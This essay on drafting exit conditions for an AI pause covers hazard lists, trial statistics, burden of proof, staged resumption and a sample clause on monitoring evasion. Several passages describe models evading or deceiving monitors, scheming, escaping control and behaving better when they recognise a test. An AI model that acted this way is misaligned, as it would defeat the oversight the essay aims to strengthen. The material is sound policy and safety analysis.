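The unpublished BIS evaluation of diversion risks, along with any CAISI test results behind it, could change this classification. If it shows that officials lowered their estimate of the original danger because weaker models could do the same things, new safety evidence contributed much more to ending the suspension than this classification implies. If it shows that the risk became acceptable only once the classifier worked, the added safeguard was decisive. If BIS wrote the evaluation after Lutnick had agreed to the deal, the commitments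 probably ended the suspension.

Earlier pauses tended to be shorter when waiting hurt the people deciding, but this suspension ended quickly even though it hurt Anthropic and its customers far more than it hurt Commerce. A likelier reason for the speed is that one department and one company could settle the matter privately, without writing rules for anyone else.

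## How to write exit conditions for an AI pause

The exit condition of an AI pause has to name who decides whether to end it and specify what happens if they reach no decision. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models did not do this. Deciding how much should depend on test results is harder, because nobody can yet define the exact result that would show a much more capable model to be safe.

### Should only evidence end a pause?

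Some people would end an AI pause only on new safety evidence. If developers stopped because their models might escape human control, and a year later nobody knows how likely that is, resuming exposes everyone to the same danger that justified stopping. Companies that help write a procedure could also shape it to suit themselves. And NIH corrected its recombinant DNA rules every few months, but an AI accident might be impossible to recover from, which would leave regulators no chance to correct theirs.

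A pause that ends only on a safety finding may never end, or governments may abandon it. Some findings can't be established by any feasible test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives a harm rate below which no feasible number of clean trials is informative. A government that has promised to wait for an unattainable finding will eventually face a recession or a rival that is catching up. If it then gives way, work will restart without the evidence or a procedure for restarting.

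Others think a sound procedure is enough to end a pause. Such a procedure can lower a risk that nobody has measured, as better training for reactor operators did, and it can produce evidence that the pause could not.

An exit procedure risks certifying a model that nobody understands. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the safety engineers' term "paper safety" for documents that merely rubber-stamp a system. A review body can meet every deadline and publish every form without its members knowing whether the model is dangerous.

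Much of this disagreement depends on whether people could notice and correct a mistake after work resumes. If a model sometimes gives bad medical advice, regulators will hear about it and can tighten the rules, so a good procedure is a reasonable exit condition. If a model might copy itself beyond its developer's reach, people might not be able to correct even the first failure, so the case for requiring a finding is much stronger. A pause that covers both hazards can use a different condition for each. But even a finding may change nothing without a procedure for acting on it, as happened with the whaling moratorium.

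### 1. List the hazards separately

The May 2025 suspension of gain-of-function research used one broad category and stopped tuberculosis projects that had little to do with pandemics. Drafters of an AI pause could make the same mistake by naming only "the risks of advanced AI". They might instead list specific risks, namely that a model could help someone make biological weapons, be stolen, or escape human control.

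Listing each hazard separately lets the restrictions for that hazard end on evidence about it. It also shows which activity to halt. Most people could misuse a model only after its release, so misuse is mainly a reason to restrict release. A model could evade its developer's control during training or internal use, which is a reason to restrict training.

Listing a separate exit condition for each hazard seems better than setting a single broad one, provided that whoever judges the evidence can add newly discovered hazards and must publish the reason for adding them. Supporters of a single condition can point out that hazards interact, since thieves who steal a model can strip out its safeguards. A list may also omit the danger that turns out to matter most, and each entry gives opponents of resuming another way to prolong the pause.

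### 2. Say which findings would count, and which would count against

In 2014 the US government promised to assess gain-of-function research but never said what result would keep the funding frozen. A drafter can avoid this omission by listing, for each hazard, which findings would support resuming and which would count against it. The second list is harder to write but more revealing, because if nobody can name a result that would delay the restart, the assessment is a formality.

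The threshold can be absolute or comparative. An absolute threshold, such as "The model evades monitoring in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks", addresses the hazard directly but takes a lot of testing to establish. A comparative one, such as "The model evades monitoring no more often than today's models do", is easier to check, but a model could meet it and still be dangerous if today's models already are. A comparative threshold is good enough for harms that society already tolerates at their current level, but catastrophic harms justify the extra testing that an absolute threshold requires.

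Alaga and Schuett suggest in *Coordinated Pausing* that the threshold for resuming should be higher than the one for pausing, with harder and more varied tests. This would stop a developer from adjusting a model until it barely passes the test it just failed. The drawback is that a model safe enough to avoid triggering a pause might still fail the tests for resuming.

Drafters should be wary of any exit condition that requires showing a model's abilities are below a limit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. If ending a pause had required models to stay below 40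 hours, METR's estimate could not have shown whether Claude Opus 4.6 met the condition.

Part of the problem was a shortage of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) reported that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong essay, calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars.

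### How many clean tests are enough?

If a model fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 100. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, testers need about 47,000 trials in total, with no other failures, for the same bound.

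With fewer trials, a clean record may be almost no evidence of safety. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment with tool failures scheduled at random, at rates from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 10,000. No failures occurred in any of the 90 groups of trials. Each group had at most 50 trials, so the formula predicts that about 88 of the 90 would have no failures.

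Even a bound of 1 failure in 10,000 tasks may be too weak, because a developer whose models carry out a million tasks a day could still see 100 failures a day. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites work from 1993 showing that it takes very many trials to demonstrate a very small failure probability.

The formula also assumes that testers sample the conditions the model will meet in use, which fails when an adversary searches for exceptions. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, a random sample of 30,000 prompts has a 97 percent chance of missing all such prompts, but an attacker who finds one can use it every time. The failure rate then depends on how hard people look, and the number of clean trials is a poor guide to that.

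Unrepresentative tests cause a similar problem that is harder to notice. If testers run 300 prompts 100 times each, and the result depends mostly on the prompt, the 30,000 trials provide little more information than 300 would. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) shows how much developers' reports of zero or near-zero failures differ. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and a report on Google's Gemini used between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. An exit condition should therefore specify how testers choose the trials, how many they run and what counts as a failure.

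That last definition can help when a harm is too rare to measure easily. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that a stricter scoring rule, which counts borderline outputs, raises the measured rate, sometimes enough to make a rare harm testable. For instance, testers will find more cases if they count failed attempts at sabotage as well as successful ones. But someone then has to justify an estimate of how often an attempt would lead to harm.

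### When a model can tell that it is a test

More trials don't help if the model behaves differently in them than in real use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that some models do. Anthropic found internal signs that a model suspected it was being tested in about 26 percent of problems from one coding benchmark and 16 percent of a destructive-coding test, but in under 1 percent of real conversations that users had agreed to share. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model took more covert actions when they suppressed its reasoning about its situation, which suggests that recognizing a test can make a model behave better.

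In a hypothetical example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests and appears to pass because the rules allow 10 percent in use. But if other evidence indicates that the model schemes 20 percentage points less often when it recognizes a test, the true rate in use is 25 percent. Running the same tests 30,000 more times would only measure the 5 percent more precisely.

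One proposal is to give a model the same tasks in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and compare the results. This is a good requirement for an exit condition, but it won't work for dangerous tasks that exist only as tests, because they have no ordinary setting to compare with.

### 3. Keep the necessary research legal

When scientists deferred tumor virus experiments in 1974, they also deferred the most direct test of how dangerous those experiments were. Drafters can avoid this problem by naming an experiment that could produce each finding from the previous step and checking that the pause allows that experiment.

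A halt on all work with powerful models is easier to enforce than one that exempts safety research, because inspectors don't have to decide which training runs qualify. Developers would have every reason to say that theirs did. Safety tests can also be hazardous. *Coordinated Pausing* compares some of them to gain-of-function research, since the tester tries to bring out the behavior that people fear. But a halt this wide may leave researchers studying models too weak to show the problem.

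A small drafting error can also block a remedy. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes halting the fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) of any model that fails its tests, but it also lists fine-tuning as a way to make such a model safer. A developer who followed the halt literally could not use that remedy. An exemption for retraining a model under supervision, without releasing it, would fix this.

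Permitting studies won't by itself produce evidence. In the 2014 funding pause, for example, accident records went uncollected. The text of an AI pause should assign each study to someone, with funding and a due date.

### 4. Name the judge and place the burden of proof

The flu researchers who stopped work in 2012 decided for themselves when their pause had met its aims. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett list other options for AI as well as letting each developer decide alone. Developers could decide together, or leave the decision to an outside auditor or a regulator. A developer knows its own models best but loses the most by waiting, and a joint decision among competitors might break antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett found a single auditor for all developers particularly promising, though they expected companies to hesitate before giving one body so much power.

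Outside judges need to see the evidence and be able to show it to others. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. That concern is legitimate, particularly during a pause, but the redactions prevent the public from checking METR's judgment. A second outside team with the same access would help check it.

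Someone still has to judge whether a written threshold has been met. Anthropic's policy contains one for "dramatically accelerated progress", which roughly means that AI has doubled the fastest pace of progress sustained before AI contributed much to research. In November 2026 the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's report and the policy, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had probably already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

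The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be. It makes sense to place it on the developer, as Japan's nuclear regulator did with the owner of Tsuruga 2, because the developer has the models, the data and the money to study them. But requiring the developer to rule out every danger amounts to a permanent ban. As a compromise, the developer could carry the burden until it has answered every listed question. After that, the judge could refuse only by naming a specific gap and saying what would close it.

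### What a safety case adds

In a safety case, the developer has to explain how test results support a claim about a particular system in a particular use, so reviewers can challenge each step of the reasoning. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot evade monitoring, based on tests of an earlier model. A reviewer could accept every result and still reject the inference that the new model would behave the same way.

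British regulators introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, and Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term but little of the method. In other industries, engineers build the safety case from the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written about safety cases at release, which often argue that the developer looked for problems and found none. An aircraft's safety depends on decisions engineers make throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the argument that it is safe to fly. Feakins and colleagues also criticize an AI template that gives evidence for the claim of "no risk of novel cyberattack" but no argument linking the evidence to the claim.

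This criticism matters even more for a ban on training, where a case written only for release would come too late. When a developer asks to resume, the model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test it. The developer's case has to rest on smaller models, the training plan, the security of the building and the points at which staff would stop the run.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that writing safety cases harms developers' thinking and that they should concentrate on gathering evidence. This is plausible because a team told to argue for safety will look for facts that support it. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper case collects evidence about risks throughout development. That is reasonable for a conscientious developer, but for others, the judge could pay a separate team to write the opposing case.

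### 5. Fix what happens if the deadline passes

The White House gave officials 120 days to replace the gain-of-function policy in 2025, and nothing happened when they missed the date. A deadline needs a default outcome in case it is missed, but any default gives the side it favors a reason to stall. Finke mentions a useful variation on the five-year plan, in which only a chosen subset of governments has to agree before moving to the next phase, so a single holdout can't decide the matter.

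The harm from a missed deadline depends on who remains outside the pause. The gain-of-function funding pause lasted 38 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that trend held, the time horizons of a developer outside an AI pause of the same length would double between ten and eleven times (38 ÷ 3.6). Ten doublings would multiply the time horizon by 1,024, from 27 hours, the top of METR's range for public models, to tasks that take a person about 14 years of full-time work.

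That figure depends heavily on the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, though the horizons were less certain. But METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time, for 2019 to 2025, was about seven months, which would give only five or six doublings and a factor of about 43. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks exaggerate what models do in real work. Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally, at an 80 percent success rate, and 41 times as long as Google's.

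A developer outside the pause would also start behind, and might slow down without the leaders' chips and published research. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, or roughly two doublings at the current rate. The calculation has little bearing on a pause that covers every capable developer. But if a pause leaves out a serious competitor, even the slower trend is a strong reason not to let the deadline slip by years.

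### 6. Resume in stages

NIH lifted the gain-of-function funding pause in one step, before anyone had seen the new review process work. An AI pause could instead end gradually, with the computing limit raised in steps so that each new model is close to one that people have already tested. Finke separates the conditions for raising the limit from those for ending the agreement, so governments can allow a somewhat larger model without promising to remove the limit. Each license can also include conditions that must be met by a set date, like those for hydrogen control at the Sequoyah reactor.

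Raising a limit in stages requires a new decision for each increase, which takes time and gives opponents another chance to block it. Reviewers may also get used to saying yes. After four threefold increases, the limit is 81 times its original level, although nobody approved more than a tripling at once. A full review after every second or third stage, starting from the original hazard, would guard against that.

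### 7. Say what would bring the pause back

Howard Lutnick gave no criteria for restoring the controls on Anthropic's models. With criteria, developers would know what to avoid, and officials would not have to improvise during an emergency.

An automatic trigger works fast and is hard to lobby against, but *Coordinated Pausing* warns that developers who are behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. Leaving the decision to officials avoids false alarms, but they hesitate when a halt would be expensive. A short automatic stop, which officials must then confirm or lift, gets most of the benefit of both.

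The text also has to specify what stopping involves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Meta 50 percent for its policy on halting development. The evaluation found a clear commitment and process, but too little detail on how Meta would stop and contain the work, and nothing on withdrawing a model already in use. If a developer has let the public download a model, nobody can withdraw it. Drafters who want the pause to be reversible should restrict such releases in the early stages.

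### A twelve-month ban, with one clause written out

Suppose that, for twelve months from 1 March 2027, the countries with the leading developers ban training runs above 10²⁷ floating-point operations (an illustrative limit). One of the hazards they list is that a model might secretly get around its developer's monitoring. The clause for that hazard could read as follows.

1. The hazard is that a model trained above the limit disables, deceives or bypasses its developer's monitoring while it works inside the company. Any attempt to do so is an evasion, whether or not it succeeds.
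2. A developer that wants to exceed the limit must submit a safety case for the planned run. It must report 30,000 trials of its most capable existing model without an evasion, on different tasks that the inspectorate draws at random from the company's ordinary work. An outside team must have spent 60 days trying to provoke an evasion that the monitoring misses, and failed. The developer must explain why these results should hold for the larger model.
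3. An evasion in the trials, a success by the outside team, or evidence that the model behaves better when it recognizes a test counts against resuming. The developer must then find and correct the cause and start again with new tasks. It must report every attempt.
4. Developers may train models below the limit. They may study, attack and retrain existing models, but may not release the retrained versions without the inspectorate's consent.
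5. An inspectorate of five people with no financial ties to a developer decides by majority within 60 days. It sees all the evidence unredacted and publishes its reasons. The developer bears the burden of proof, but a refusal must name the gap and say what would close it.
6. If no application has succeeded by 29 February 2028, the ban continues and the inspectorate publishes a list of the missing evidence. If none has succeeded by 31 August 2028, the inspectorate must license one experimental run of up to three times the limit, in an isolated facility, solely to obtain that evidence. The ban on other runs continues until an application succeeds or two thirds of the governments vote to end it.
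7. A successful application permits one run of up to three times the limit. The developer must stop twice during the run to test the model. Any further increase requires a new application, based on trials of the new model.
8. If monitoring misses an evasion in real use, or a developer withholds evidence, all developers must halt runs above the original limit within 72 hours, and the developer concerned must take the affected model out of use. After 30 days the inspectorate lifts the halt or extends it for up to six months, with reasons.

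The trials would be quick, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, but checking 30,000 recordings at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. Reviewers would probably use AI systems to do most of the checking, and those systems might share the blind spots of the model under review.

Developers would have to report every attempt because repeated testing can let an unsafe model pass by luck. A model that evades monitoring once in 10,000 tasks has about a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without doing so. If its developer can run the test ten times without fixing anything, the chance of passing at least once rises to 40 percent. The inspectorate would need to know about the failed attempts to judge how much evidence a pass provides.

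Both sides of the dispute would object most to Part 6. Someone who wants only evidence to count could complain that two thirds of the governments can end the ban without any, and that the experimental run takes some of the risk before anyone has shown it to be acceptable. Those who trust procedure could object that the ban might last for years. For a hazard that might be irreversible, keeping the ban in place by default seems right, but this is tolerable only if few capable developers are outside it. At METR's current doubling time, an outsider would improve about tenfold in the first twelve months and 32-fold by the end of August 2028.

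The last sentence of part 2 is the weakest part, because 30,000 trials of an existing model don't directly show how a model trained with three times the computing power will behave. A threefold increase is less likely to cause a sudden change than a hundredfold one, and the two stops during the run give the developer a chance to catch such a change. But the inspectorate would still have to approve the first run based on an argument about how the new model will behave.
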